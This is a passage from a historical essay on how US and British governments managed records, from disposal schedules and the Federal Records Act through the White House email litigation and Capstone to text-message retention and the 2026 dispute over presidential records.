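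The head of an agency submitted the agency's own schedule to the Archivist, who examined it and sent Congress the entries that seemed acceptable. A joint committee then reported on them. If the committee did not report by the end of the session, the Archivist could authorise the destruction alone. Agencies also needed written consent from the Comptroller General, the head of the General Accounting Office, before destroying papers about unsettled accounts.

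According to notes in the U.S. Code (2024), a 1970 law removed the joint committee from the process. The Archivist now decides whether records may be destroyed, and may ask congressional committees for advice about records of special interest to them. The National Archives says more than 250 agencies have a designated records officer.

### Emmett Leahy and the Federal Records Act

Federal agencies added about a million cubic feet of records a year during the Second World War. A 1946 presidential order required all agencies to run continuing programmes for managing records, but Krauskopf reports that many failed to comply or did so in name only.

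In January 1948 Emmett Leahy, a former National Archives employee who had built up the navy's wartime records programme, suggested that the Hoover Commission study government records. The commission, a bipartisan inquiry into the organisation of the executive branch under former President Herbert Hoover, did not have records on its agenda until then. In April it hired the National Records Management Council, a non-profit organisation that Leahy directed, to do the study for $8,250.

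Leahy wrote the report himself. He estimated that the government held about 18.5 million cubic feet of records and spent more than $1.2 billion a year on making and keeping them, but did not explain how he arrived at these figures. He recommended a comprehensive records law, a qualified records manager in every department, and a central records agency that would absorb the National Archives. Critics complained that the report was a sales document. It covered warehouses and filing cabinets at length but barely addressed whether officials were recording the right things.

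In 1949 Congress put the National Archives inside the new General Services Administration, which managed buildings and supplies, instead of creating the separate agency Leahy had proposed. The Archivist objected to the move, and the National Archives did not regain its independence until 1985.

The disposal laws had mostly dealt with existing papers. The Federal Records Act, which President Truman approved on 5 September 1950, went further by requiring the head of every agency to make adequate records of its decisions and essential transactions. Agencies also had to control the creation, use and retirement of their records. The General Services Administration ran cheap warehouses, called federal records centres, for files no longer in daily use but too recent to destroy.

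By June 1954 agencies reported that schedules covered 95 percent of their records. In that fiscal year the government created 2.9 million cubic feet of records and destroyed 3.5 million, so the total fell after decades of growth. The agencies were reporting on themselves, but the total probably could not have fallen unless they had actually destroyed a great many records.

The financial savings are less certain. Leahy's task force had forecast savings of at least $32 million a year. The later estimate that the government had saved $34 million came from a second task force, which he also chaired. In 1954, the second task force called its subject "paperwork management" because people had come to think that records management meant only storage and disposal. The duty to create good records had received much less attention.

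### Britain's two reviews

Britain also had disposal schedules, under an act of 1877, but its departments had built up huge backlogs of unsorted files. A committee under Sir James Grigg, the wartime Secretary of State for War, proposed in 1954 that officials review most files twice. About five years after a file went out of use, the department would destroy it unless it still needed the file for its own business. When the surviving files were 25 years old, the department and the Public Record Office, the national archive, would decide which had lasting historical value.

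The committee assumed that a historically important file would usually still be useful to the department at the first review. That assumption is doubtful, because historians may badly want the arguments of officials who lost a policy dispute, while the department has little use for them.

The Public Records Act 1958 gave overall responsibility for public records to the Lord Chancellor, a government minister. It required departments to select the records worth keeping, under the guidance of the Keeper of Public Records, and to transfer them to the archive by the time they were thirty years old. The public could normally see them once they were fifty years old. The act left the two reviews to administrative practice and created no offence of destroying records, so British officials risked less than American ones if they destroyed the wrong file.

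An American schedule determines in advance whether a whole class of records, including those not yet written, will be kept or destroyed. This takes little work, but an unusual file can be destroyed along with the routine ones. Grigg's reviewers had a chance to notice such a file, but only if the department had someone available to open it.

### Did schedules legalise the loss of history?

Schedules gave officials legal cover for destroying papers that historians might want. Officials also had a motive, since destroying papers freed office space immediately and they would have left long before a historian needed the records. The Agriculture Department's experience shows that this danger was real.

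But the worst known losses came from officials who decided alone or from reviewers who saw only titles. Keeping everything had also failed to protect historical records, because fire, damp and insects damaged them. Beers argued that most disposable papers duplicate something in another file, and that an agency can be sure of keeping the right copy only if its schedule covers all its records. He worked for the National Archives, which ran the system, but his argument is sound for duplicates.

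The case for destroying records on a schedule is weaker for papers that become important later. The General Accounting Office normally let agencies destroy their copies of bills of lading, the documents that record a shipment of goods, after three to five years. Around 1950 it began rechecking the government's wartime freight payments, and in some cases payments as far back as 1931. The archivists had to tell agencies to keep the bills until the audits were over. Agencies that had already destroyed their wartime copies on schedule could not help the auditors. In 1877, Hayes's inspectors had opposed destroying any records for much the same reason.

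## Email and the dispute over paper printouts, 1985 to 1999

Retention schedules were designed for files, but in the 1980s White House staff began doing much of their business on a computer system whose contents nobody treated as files. Journalists and historians then fought the government in court for more than a decade over whether paper printouts could replace the electronic originals.

The White House email system was PROFS, an IBM package that also included calendars and word processing. The National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy and defence staff, used it from April 1985, and the rest of the Executive Office of the President from November 1986, according to the archives consultant Bearman (1993) in *The Implications of Armstrong v. Executive of the President*. About 1,300 people eventually had access to White House email. Many of their messages, called notes,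 were as long and substantive as memoranda, and some contained classified material.

After a user read a note, it stayed in that user's personal log unless the user deleted it. From time to time the agencies copied the whole system onto backup tapes so they could restore it after a breakdown. If a user deleted a note after one of these copies, the note was still on the tape.

### Iran-Contra and the last day of the Reagan administration

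Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North of the NSC staff and his superiors secretly arranged to sell arms to Iran and use the profits to help the Contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. North destroyed papers that might have implicated the staff. He also deleted notes from PROFS, but they survived on backup tapes and helped expose the scheme. The Tower Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the affair, used the notes, as did Congress and the independent counsel. The Justice Department later used White House email in its prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama.

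The administration nevertheless planned to erase whatever remained on the system when Reagan's term ended on 20 January 1989. Scott Armstrong, a journalist, directed the National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents. He and his colleagues warned the Archivist of the United States, who did nothing, and on 19 January they sued. That afternoon a federal judge temporarily barred the government from disposing of the tapes, and the government then agreed to keep them until the case ended.

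### The case for printing

The government had a reasonable argument for keeping email records on paper. Its agencies told staff to print any email that qualified as a record, or to write its contents into a memorandum, and to file the paper. Records staff knew how to manage paper, and filing a message on paper kept it with other documents on the same subject, which was hard to do in PROFS. The government's lawyers argued that once the printout was in the file, the electronic version was only a convenience copy and did not count as a record.

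They added that the law requires "adequate" documentation of "essential" transactions, and that lists of recipients and times of receipt fell outside that requirement. An ordinary letter or telephone call often leaves no record of when somebody received it. Offices had also accepted imperfect copies before, such as unsigned carbon copies.

The White House was not unusual. In a 1990 handbook, the National Archives noted that most agencies had decided to print their email and file the paper, a practice known as print-and-file. It also warned that this would work only if all employees clearly understood that they had to do it.

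### What a printout left out

Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the government's argument in January 1993, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit did the same in August. Both opinions, titled *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President*, depend on how PROFS stored a message.

Suppose an official sent a note about an arms shipment to a distribution list called List A. The computer kept the names on the list in a separate file. The screen showed only "List A", so the printout did too, and a later reader could not tell from it who had received the note. The sender's name might appear only as a user code or nickname. If the sender had asked for an acknowledgement, the system recorded when the recipient opened the note, but that time never appeared on paper.

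An investigator would need both the names and the time to learn whether a particular official had heard about the shipment before it left. Richey pointed out that what officials knew, and when, had been a key question in both Watergate and Iran-Contra.

Judge Patricia Wald wrote the appeals court's opinion. The government had conceded at the hearing that some of the email met the definition of a record. Wald reasoned that a record can lose that status only if it is an extra copy of another document, and that a printout without the names and times is not the same document as the original. She called the two "kissing cousins" rather than identical twins. The electronic notes therefore remained records after printing, and no agency could destroy them without the Archivist's approval.

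The government's lawyers also argued that an agency may decide the missing details are not worth preserving. Wald replied that an agency has some discretion over whether a document is a record, but may not remove parts from a whole series of documents that are records. The agencies' claim to discretion was also weak because they admitted they had never surveyed what was on the system. Wald rejected the comparison with letters and telephone calls because the White House already had this information and was taking no steps to keep it.

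The plaintiffs did not win everything. Richey refused their request to declare everything on the system a record because some of it plainly was not. Wald left agencies free to delete unimportant email under an approved schedule. She also did not decide whether a complete printout, with all the names and times, could count as a copy, and the National Archives later based its policy on the possibility that it could.

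### Information that exists only in the system

Older copying methods also lost information, but a clerk could compare a carbon copy with the letter and see that the signature was missing. An official who printed a PROFS note could not check the printout this way, because the missing information had never appeared on the screen.

Paper offices had also relied on their routines to prove that they had sent a letter. PROFS could produce better evidence automatically, but the White House discarded it by keeping only the printouts.

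Bearman describes a record as having content (the text), structure (which includes links to earlier messages) and context (who sent it to whom, when and in the course of what business). In January 1990 a group of experts, including several National Archives staff, met to discuss the problems that the PROFS case had raised. They could not agree to rule out printing electronic records, but they did agree that any printout had to include everything the system held about the message. Government lawyers still defended the incomplete printouts for another three years. Bearman is not a neutral witness, because he was a leading advocate of the experts' approach, but the judges reached much the same view on their own.

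### How the White House came to rely on each user

No archivist helped the White House choose or install PROFS. As a result, staff could not easily find a document unless they knew what its author had named it.

The people who ran the computers expected staff to delete most of their notes regularly to save space. According to Bearman, they gave no written instructions on how or when to do this, or how to choose which notes to delete. Some users never deleted anything and others deleted everything. The tapes made on the last day of the Reagan administration held email going back to the start of the system, mostly because so many people had ignored the request to delete it.

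Staff also had little idea of what to keep. Before the lawsuit, none of the NSC's written guidance contained the full legal definition of a federal record. The manual for the rest of the Executive Office quoted the definition but did not explain how to save anything in electronic form. In June 1991, almost five years after it introduced PROFS, the Executive Office first gave staff recordkeeping instructions that mentioned email. The instructions told staff not to use email for official records information and, if they did, to print it or incorporate it in a memorandum. Richey found these instructions too vague to preserve anything reliably.

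The NSC's records staff supervised paper much more closely than email. When Reagan left office, they went through all the paper files, even those that employees considered personal, but did not look at the email. Under the National Archives' handbook, only records officers were supposed to decide whether files were records, but each user decided alone about their own email.

In May 1992 the NSC installed a program that required users to label every note as a presidential record, a federal record or non-record material. The program automatically sent copies of presidential and federal records to the records office. It did not copy notes labelled non-record, so nobody checked them. The NSC had told staff in a memorandum that same month that the most common types of email were not records. A user who was in a hurry, or who had something to hide, could avoid having a note copied by labelling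 it non-record.

The National Archives could have caught some of this. Its regulations called for periodic evaluations of agency records programmes, but it had never evaluated the programmes of the NSC or the Executive Office, reviewed their guidelines or inspected their email systems. Bearman thinks that archivists, both there and elsewhere, lacked the experience and theory to tell agencies what to do. That explains the lack of good rules for email better than it explains the missing evaluations and inspections. The appeals court ordered the agencies to begin periodic reviews of their employees' electronic recordkeeping.

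### The tapes and the contempt order

The tapes were not safe even after the plaintiffs won the case. The American Historical Association reported that the courts let the outgoing Bush administration clear its computers for the Clinton staff, provided that it first copied everything unaltered onto backup tapes. On 19 January 1993, the day before the inauguration, the White House moved thousands of tapes to the National Archives. Richey later found that the move had damaged the tapes and that the Archives had failed to recopy Reagan-era tapes that were nearing the end of their useful life.

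In May 1993 Richey held the government in civil contempt for its treatment of the tapes and its failure to write adequate new guidelines. He threatened fines of $50,000 a day, which would double in each of the next two weeks. The appeals court reversed the contempt finding because Richey had declared the old guidelines unlawful but had never ordered the agencies to write new ones by a particular date, and a court can hold a party in contempt only for violating a clear order. It sent the question of the tapes back to him.

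The Environmental Protection Agency's contempt case ten years later went differently because the judge's order had plainly forbidden the agency to destroy the material.

### The 1994 archive and the 1995 rules

The White House, the office that had caused the lawsuit, introduced an Automated Records Management System in 1994 under Clinton. The system automatically copied staff email into a central archive without anyone having to print it.

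Other agencies instead got new rules from NARA in August 1995, which required them to keep the names of the sender and recipients and the date with every email that was a record. If a system used nicknames or distribution lists, the agency also had to keep the names of the people they referred to. An agency with paper files could still print its email, as long as staff printed this information too.

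The rules fixed the defect that Wald had identified, but an employee still had to recognise each record, print it and file it correctly, perhaps dozens of times a day. NARA later reduced this burden with Capstone, under which agencies keep or destroy email according to the account holder's role.

### General Records Schedule 20

NARA also issued a new version of General Records Schedule 20 (GRS 20) in August 1995. It told agencies to delete email from the email system once they had copied it to a recordkeeping system, which could be electronic, paper or microfilm. They could delete word-processing files once they had copied them in the same way and no longer needed them for revisions. An agency that wanted to keep the originals longer had to ask for an exception.

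Armstrong and other researchers sued again, this time with the advocacy group Public Citizen and organisations of librarians and historians. They accepted that agencies would have to destroy some electronic records, but they objected to a single schedule for the whole government that did not separate valuable records from useless ones.

Judge Friedman (1997), in *Public Citizen v. Carlin*, struck the schedule down for three reasons. First, Congress had meant general schedules for routine housekeeping records, such as payroll and purchasing. GRS 20 treated a Secretary of State's email about a decision to go to war like a file about buying desks because both were on a computer. Second, the Archivist had not judged the value of the records himself. He had assumed that a paper copy always preserves their value, although a printed spreadsheet shows results without the formulas behind them, and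 a printed report usually lacks reviewers' attached comments. Third, GRS 20 did not specify a period of time, as the law required of a general schedule.

In August 1999 the appeals court reversed this ruling. Judge Ginsburg (1999), in *Public Citizen v. John Carlin, Archivist of the United States*, began with the text of the law, which allows general schedules for records "of a specified form or character" and does not mention housekeeping. Email is a form of record in the ordinary sense of "form". Judges also had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, under a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

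Ginsburg agreed with Friedman that a record's value does not depend on whether it is electronic. But GRS 20 allowed deletion only after somebody had copied the record, and he thought a copy reduced the value of the original. Congress had accepted the same reasoning for papers that agencies had microfilmed. Ginsburg also held that a schedule can specify a time by naming an event, in this case the copying of the record.

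In considering the advantages of electronic records, Ginsburg relied on the Archivist's finding that colleagues and later researchers could not adequately search files on individual personal computers. According to Route Fifty's *Court ruling won't end debate over archiving* (1999), he wrote that agencies had to organise their files for their own operational needs. An agency with paper files could therefore keep its email on paper too.

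The finding about searching is persuasive for the 1990s, when one employee's hard drive was a poor substitute for an orderly file. Public Citizen did not object to deleting an original that an agency had fully copied to an electronic recordkeeping system, so the dispute was only about paper. Ginsburg's claim that there was "no risk" of losing information is much weaker, because it holds only if employees actually make complete copies. GRS 20 did not require anyone to check this before the original was deleted, and Richey had already found that White House staff made such decisions unsupervised.

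While Friedman's ruling was in force, NARA told agencies to separately schedule the electronic copies of their program records, which cover an agency's main work. NARA suspended the instruction after winning the appeal, as the list of bulletins in the National Archives' *Electronic Records Work Group* shows. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 6 March 2000. Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules in favor of NARA on electronic records suit* (2000) reports that Armstrong predicted a "Carlin gap", named after the Archivist John Carlin, in the nation's records.

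### What private plaintiffs can enforce

Armstrong and his allies had to bring these cases indirectly. In 1980 the Supreme Court had held, in a dispute over Henry Kissinger's papers, that the records acts give private people no right to sue directly to stop an agency from destroying or removing records. Researchers can instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency policies that are arbitrary or unlawful. The D.C. Circuit's *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991) established how far this applies to records, and the 1993 ruling also addressed presidential papers.

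| Complaint | What a private plaintiff can do |
|---|---|
| An agency's guidelines let staff destroy records | Ask a court to set the guidelines aside |
| The Archivist approves an unlawful schedule | Ask a court to set the schedule aside |
| An official breaks sound guidelines and destroys records | Sue only to make the agency head or Archivist tell Congress and ask the Attorney General to act |
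| White House guidelines label agency records as presidential | Ask a court to review the definition |
| The president mismanages or destroys genuine presidential records | Nothing while the president is in office |

A plaintiff can therefore challenge a bad recordkeeping rule much more easily than an official's violation of a rule. If an official deletes a file that the rules require the office to keep, the most a researcher can get is a request to the Attorney General, who belongs to the same administration.

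The last row of the table became more important after 1993. Presidential records come under a separate law, the Presidential Records Act, which gives the president almost complete control over them while in office. The act was again before the D.C. Circuit in 2026, when former NARA officials filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae by Former National Archives and Records Administration Officials* (2026). Whether a document is presidential or federal depends partly on whether the office that made it is an agency. According to the Justice Department's *Armstrong Argument Scheduled*, Richey ruled in 1995 that the NSC was an agency because it exercised substantial authority independently of the president. A divided appeals court reversed him in 1996. The NSC's email, which had started the dispute, then came under the president's control, and Armstrong could no longer use the Federal Records Act to challenge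 how the NSC kept it.

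## Automatic capture of email and text messages, 2000 to 2026

The rules that NARA defended all the way to the Supreme Court left each employee to recognise and file the emails that counted as records, but few did. *Declaration of Jason R. Baron* (Baron, 2026), a sworn statement for a lawsuit over White House records, explains why. Baron was the Justice Department's lead lawyer in the Armstrong case from 1992 and also defended General Records Schedule 20. In 2000 he moved to NARA, where he helped design the automatic system that replaced filing by hand.

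### Filing by hand

Agencies with paper files told employees to print each email record. Agencies with records software told them to drag each one into the right category of the retention schedule. Under NARA's regulations, this duty applied to email records that the agency needed to keep for more than 180 days. Employees had to read each message with the schedule in mind to decide where it belonged.

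A manager who handled 100 work emails a day and took 15 seconds to decide what to do with each would spend 25 minutes a day filing, or nearly 100 hours a year. The benefit would go to a court, a successor or a historian years later, and nobody would notice at the time if the manager skipped the filing. In Baron's experience, compliance was minimal, and the burden was especially heavy for senior officials, whose messages historians are most likely to want.

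He helped create the alternative, so he has a stake in this judgment. But a British review with no connection to the American programme reached much the same conclusion.

### Britain's shared drives

Sir Alex Allan, a former chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, reviewed the government's digital records for the Cabinet Office in 2015. Many departments had bought electronic systems that required staff to identify official records and save them there. Allan found that staff thought this burdensome and often kept their work on shared drives instead. As a result, almost every department had a mass of poorly organised and indexed documents.

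A shared drive fails differently from the White House system of the 1980s. The documents usually survive, but a later reader may find nine versions of a briefing with no sign of which one the minister saw. The two reviews that Sir James Grigg proposed in 1954 assumed that an official could open a file and judge it as a whole, but a shared drive doesn't group documents into files of that kind.

Email was less likely to survive. From late 2004 the prime minister's office automatically deleted messages after about three months unless somebody had saved them. Combining automatic deletion with filing by hand is the riskiest arrangement, because every message an official forgets to file is lost. The freedom of information law did make it a crime to destroy information to block a request for it.

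### How Capstone works

NARA responded with Capstone, which it set out in guidance and a general schedule in the mid-2010s. An agency using Capstone classifies email accounts instead of individual messages. Capstone works in four steps.

1. The agency lists the senior positions whose email it will keep permanently, such as its head, the deputies and the directors of its main programmes, and NARA approves the list.
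2. The email system keeps everything that those accounts send or receive, and the holders do not have to file anything.
3. The agency eventually transfers the email from those accounts to the National Archives.
4. The agency keeps email from all other accounts for up to seven years and then deletes it. It can ask NARA for an exception if its work requires a different period.

Suppose in March 2020 a contract specialist emails her manager to say that a supplier's test results look false, and the manager forwards the warning to the deputy secretary. The deputy secretary has a Capstone account, so the agency keeps that copy permanently. It may delete the other two copies in March 2027. If the manager never forwards the warning, no copy reaches the National Archives unless somebody puts one in the contract file or a legal hold stops the deletion.

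Under Capstone, an agency therefore permanently keeps a Cabinet secretary's emails about lunch, but after seven years it may delete a junior engineer's email that correctly predicted an accident. This is a serious weakness, because investigators may want to find warnings that never reached senior officials. But under the old rules the engineer would have had to file the message herself, and she probably wouldn't have. Seven years is also long enough for most audits and lawsuits, so investigators lose much less than historians do.

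Capstone also partly meets Judge Friedman's 1997 objection to a single schedule for both important and trivial email. It separates the two by account, although it also keeps the trivial email in senior officials' accounts.

### Adoption and gaps

In 2012 the White House budget office and the Archivist ordered agencies to manage all their email records electronically by 31 December 2016. The deadline ended print-and-file for email, seventeen years after the appeals court ruled that agencies could rely on it. Baron reports that more than 250 agency components have adopted Capstone voluntarily, mostly because it was the easiest way to comply. That figure counts bureaus and offices as well as departments, so it does not show what share of federal email Capstone covers.

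The White House began capturing email automatically in 1994, but when staff moved to a new email program in 2002 and 2003, it did not replace the old archive with an equivalent one. Two private groups sued in 2007 over millions of messages that seemed to be missing. By the time the parties settled in December 2009, technicians had located about 22 million. An office that captures email automatically may have to set up that capture again each time it changes its software.

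Capstone also covers only accounts that the agency runs. Hillary Clinton used a private server for all her official email as Secretary of State from 2009 to 2013. The State Department's systems held her messages only if a colleague with an official account had sent or received them.

Even so, according to Baron, NARA was preserving an estimated 643 million presidential emails in 2024, dating from the Reagan administration to the end of Donald Trump's first term.

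### What agencies report about themselves

NARA has required agencies to assess their own records programmes every year since 2009. In the first survey, 79% of agencies were at moderate or high risk of destroying records improperly. For 2024, NARA's *Federal Agency Records Management 2024 Annual Report* put 46% at moderate risk and 10% at high risk, the lowest high-risk share on record. The combined share therefore fell from 79% to 56%, a real but slow improvement over fifteen years.

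The agencies scored better on email than on anything else:

| Subject of the 2024 assessment | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records programme as a whole | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| Electronic records | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Email | 77% | 17% | 6% |

Email probably did best because software does most of the record-keeping. But the share of agencies rated low-risk for email has fallen two years in a row, from about 80% for 2022 to 79% and then 77%, and NARA says it does not know why. The high-risk share also fell in the latest year, from 10% to 6%, so more agencies now fall between the two ratings.

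All these scores are self-reported. Records officers answer a questionnaire about their own programmes, and NARA checks selected answers. In the 2024 survey, 55% of agencies said they were using an approved Capstone schedule for text and chat messages as well as email. When NARA checked them, it found that 47% had answered wrongly. If it checked all of them, the true share was only about 30%. NARA suspects that the agencies did not know how to extend a schedule to messages, so they may have been confused rather than dishonest. Agencies that wrongly believe they are capturing their messages have little reason to start doing so.

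The senior officials responsible for records were even more confident than the records officers. Of those who reported, 97% said they ensured that their agency protected its records against unauthorised destruction or loss. The two groups answered different questions, but it is hard to see how nearly all the senior officials could be right when more than half of agencies were at moderate or high risk.

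Only 29% of agencies said their records staff actively helped make sure that new computer systems could manage records. This may be the most worrying figure in the survey, because adding capture to a finished system is usually harder than designing it in, as the White House learned with PROFS.

Agencies also had until 30 June 2024 to manage all their permanent records electronically, and 71% said they had done so. Of the 44 that missed the deadline, 22 had asked for an exception and four more planned to. The other 18 did not plan to ask or did not yet know whether they would. Nearly 40% of those 18 had fewer than 100 staff.

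### Why text messages are harder

Every official email passes through a server that the agency controls, so the agency can keep a copy without touching the employee's computer. A text message goes through a telephone company instead. Messages in an encrypted app such as Signal are even harder to capture, because only the phones in the conversation hold a readable copy, and a user can set the messages to disappear. To capture either kind, the agency has to put archiving software on the phone or rely on its owner to save the messages.

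In 2014 Congress made federal employees responsible for preserving official business they conduct on private messaging accounts. They must copy an official account on each message or forward a complete copy to one within 20 days. The rule requires filing by hand again, on a device that people mostly use for short, hurried messages.

In 2015 NARA advised agencies to set up their messaging systems to capture messages automatically, without relying on users. A 2021 law also requires the Archivist to issue regulations on preserving electronic messages. In 2023 NARA let agencies extend Capstone from email to messages, so that all the messages on a senior official's work phone could become permanent records.

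Baron argues that the technology for capturing messages automatically is well known and widely available, but the three agencies he names as examples are less impressive than he suggests. The Commerce Department automatically archives texts on at least some of its systems. The policy he quotes from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services says only that the agency "may" use capture software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put such software on the phones of 200 senior officials, but his source for this is an inspector general's review of how the agency lost its chairman's texts.

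### Gary Gensler's phone

Gary Gensler chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025. In September 2023, the agency's technology staff erased his government phone, deleting nearly a year of text messages dating back to October 2022. The inspector general published a review of the loss in 2025 under a title that began "Avoidable Errors".

As a security measure, the SEC had introduced a policy of automatically wiping phones that seemed to be out of use, in case they had been lost or stolen. Gensler was still using his phone, but it had stopped connecting properly to the system that managed the agency's devices, so the software treated it as inactive and removed the agency's data. Staff then reset the phone to its factory settings while trying to fix it. This destroyed the texts, which had not been backed up. The inspector general also found that staff had missed warnings from the system and had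 not properly understood the policy before switching it on.

The messages could be lost without anyone wanting them gone. Oliver North deleted his notes himself, but backup tapes preserved them. At the SEC, an automatic process deleted the messages, and there was no backup. An agency that automates deletion before testing its capture system can lose records faster than careless employees would.

### Officials on Signal

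The best-known case of officials using Signal came in March 2025. Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, set up a group chat in which the Defense Secretary, the Vice President and others discussed air strikes in Yemen before and during the attack. Waltz had set some messages to disappear after one week and others after four. He accidentally included Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, who published what he had read. Without this mistake, the public would probably never have heard of the chat, and no archivist would have known to ask for it.

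A watchdog group sued under the Federal Records Act. In June 2025 Judge James Boasberg declined to order an attempt to recover messages already lost, because he saw little chance that it would work, but he required the officials to seek the Attorney General's help in saving any messages still at risk. Under earlier court decisions, a private plaintiff could not expect to win much more.

The argument for Signal is respectable, since its encryption is strong and officials need to talk quickly when they are away from secure rooms. Capturing the messages also creates another copy that an enemy might steal. By May 2025 Waltz was using a modified version of the app, made by TeleMessage, that saved messages to an archive. Within days of the news that he was using it, a hacker broke into TeleMessage's systems, and the company suspended the service. The risk of theft is a reason to build the archive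 well and keep classified discussions off ordinary phones, but it does not justify disappearing messages, which hide conversations from congressional committees as well as foreign spies.

### Fines for banks, discipline for officials

Meanwhile, the SEC was punishing private firms for the same failure. Brokerage firms must keep their business communications, whatever the format. In December 2021 the SEC fined a JPMorgan subsidiary $125 million because its employees had discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email without keeping the messages. In September 2022, about three weeks before the missing year of Gensler's texts began, it announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against sixteen Wall Street firms for similar conduct.

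Failing to keep the messages was itself a violation, so the SEC did not need to show that they had concealed a fraud. The firms admitted the facts, paid penalties, and in most cases hired consultants to review their procedures. The SEC fined dozens more firms over the next two years, so the early penalties had not brought the whole industry into compliance. But they gave firms a strong reason to buy archiving software, and Baron credits such recordkeeping rules with making the tools widely available, including to government.

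No regulator can do the same to a federal agency. NARA can investigate, ask for a report and refer a case to the Attorney General, but it cannot impose a fine. The technicians who reset Gensler's phone did not act wilfully, so prosecuting them would have been difficult. An employee who intentionally breaks the 20-day rule may face discipline, but the employee's own supervisor, who may well have been in the same chat, decides whether there was a violation.

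Fining agencies the way the SEC fined firms would not make much sense. A bank's fine comes out of its owners' money, but a fine on an agency would move public money from one government account to another and might leave less for recordkeeping. The useful part of the SEC's approach is that it punished firms for not keeping messages, regardless of what the messages contained or whether anyone meant to hide them. Congress could apply the same principle to agencies through their budgets or their senior officials' careers. It has not done so, and a 2024 bill that would have made Capstone compulsory for email and messages did not become law.

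### The 2026 dispute over presidential records

All these rules depend on officials accepting a duty to keep records. In 2026 the White House disputed that duty for the president's own papers, which the Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion on 1 April that the act was unconstitutional. The executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. The White House could therefore change its practice without asking a court.

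The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) argues that the act exceeds Congress's powers and invades the president's independence. Congress may act only under powers that the Constitution gives it, and the opinion finds none that covers the president's papers. It distinguishes the president from the agencies, which Congress can regulate because it creates them. It also compares the act to a law seizing the papers of Supreme Court justices, which it says would invade the court's independence.

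History partly supports the opinion. For almost two centuries presidents treated their official papers as private property, and Congress had to negotiate for them or buy them. The lawyers quote William Howard Taft, whose commission had tried to reform every department's files. He wrote in 1916 that the president's executive office "is not a recording office". The lawyers accept that historical records were lost under this tradition, and they regard the loss as a tradeoff.

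Peterson, Carlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brief of Amici Curiae* that every president during the National Archives' first forty years voluntarily gave his papers to the public, and that Congress stepped in only after Watergate showed that a voluntary system was unsafe. The signers, who ran NARA under presidents of both parties, include John Carlin, whom researchers had sued in the 1990s for letting agencies destroy too much. The signers maintain that the act imposes a minimal burden, because NARA does much of the work and the president controls the records while in office.

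### The policy of 2 April

The White House Counsel sent staff a memo with new instructions the day after the opinion. Staff were to preserve material about their duties in any medium, use official email accounts for work and never permanently delete email. The rules for text messages were looser. Staff should keep a text only if it was the sole record of a decision or government action, or held information found nowhere else. The memo encouraged them to write up anything important in an email or memorandum instead. According to *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), by CREW, a watchdog group that sued over the policy, staff did not have to keep even these texts if they considered the action merely ministerial.

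The memo illustrated the rule with two versions of an imaginary text exchange. In both, one staff member texts another that he and "Steve" have met the president, who approved the plan. In one version he adds that he will text the agencies, and the memo tells staff to keep the exchange. In the other he asks his colleague to draft an email to the agencies recording the approval, and the colleague replies that it is in his inbox. Under the memo, staff need not keep this exchange, because the email has replaced it.

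Baron found several problems with the example. The email may not record who was in the room or exactly what the president approved. It is only a draft in somebody's inbox and may never be sent. The recipient or a later purge could delete it. When deleting the texts, neither staff member can know whether those texts will be the only evidence of the meeting.

Saving every text from every phone takes work, and most texts are trivial, so the White House's complaint about burden had some basis. But software removes most of that work, and asking staff to judge each text restores it. The memo repeated the approach of the Executive Office's 1991 email instructions, which Judge Richey had found too vague. It also went to nearly a thousand employees in offices such as the Office of Management and Budget, who come under the Federal Records Act, a law the Justice Department had not questioned.

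### The injunction and the appeal

The American Historical Association and several watchdog groups sued in April. Judge John Bates ruled on 20 May that the act was probably constitutional (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). He reasoned that Congress may make future presidential records federal property and regulate them, and that it may pass laws that help the executive branch run accountably. He did not accept that complying was an intolerable burden, because presidents had done so for almost fifty years, including Trump in his first term, and the new White House memo itself imposed many similar duties.

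He identified three kinds of record at substantial risk: electronic records on personal devices, records that the president or vice president creates, and records that the president discards. He did not include email on official accounts, which the White House had promised to keep and its own system could save automatically.

The injunction took effect on 26 May. According to DRG News (2026), it required the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers, among others, to comply with the act in full. They could not send presidential records by text or disappearing message without copying an official account. Bates did not bind Trump or Vice President JD Vance personally, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*. If the president writes a note and throws it away, the order therefore protects it only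 if somebody on his staff saves it.

The government appealed on 2 June. Bates later paused the rest of the case, but not the injunction, until the appeal was over, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. The D.C. Circuit heard arguments on 16 October. The judges seemed unpersuaded by the government and "hounded" its lawyer as they tried to find some limit to the president's authority over his own work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) quoted a conservative lawyer, Michael Edney, who described the government's move as one of many attempts to cut back laws passed after Watergate. Hard questions do not always predict a ruling, and either side could still take the case to the Supreme Court. The appeals court had not announced a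 decision by early December 2026.

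## Spreadsheets and the checks that followed their errors, 1979 to 2026

Agencies lost emails and text messages because nobody saved them. They seldom lost spreadsheets this way, because staff save them by the thousand, but a saved spreadsheet can contain wrong figures that nobody had the job of checking.

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Lotus 1-2-3 followed in 1983 and Microsoft Excel in 1985. Before spreadsheets, an official who wanted a computer to work out a budget forecast usually had to ask the data-processing department. Its programmers agreed what the program should do, wrote it, tested it and kept the code. With a spreadsheet, the official could do the whole job alone in an afternoon.

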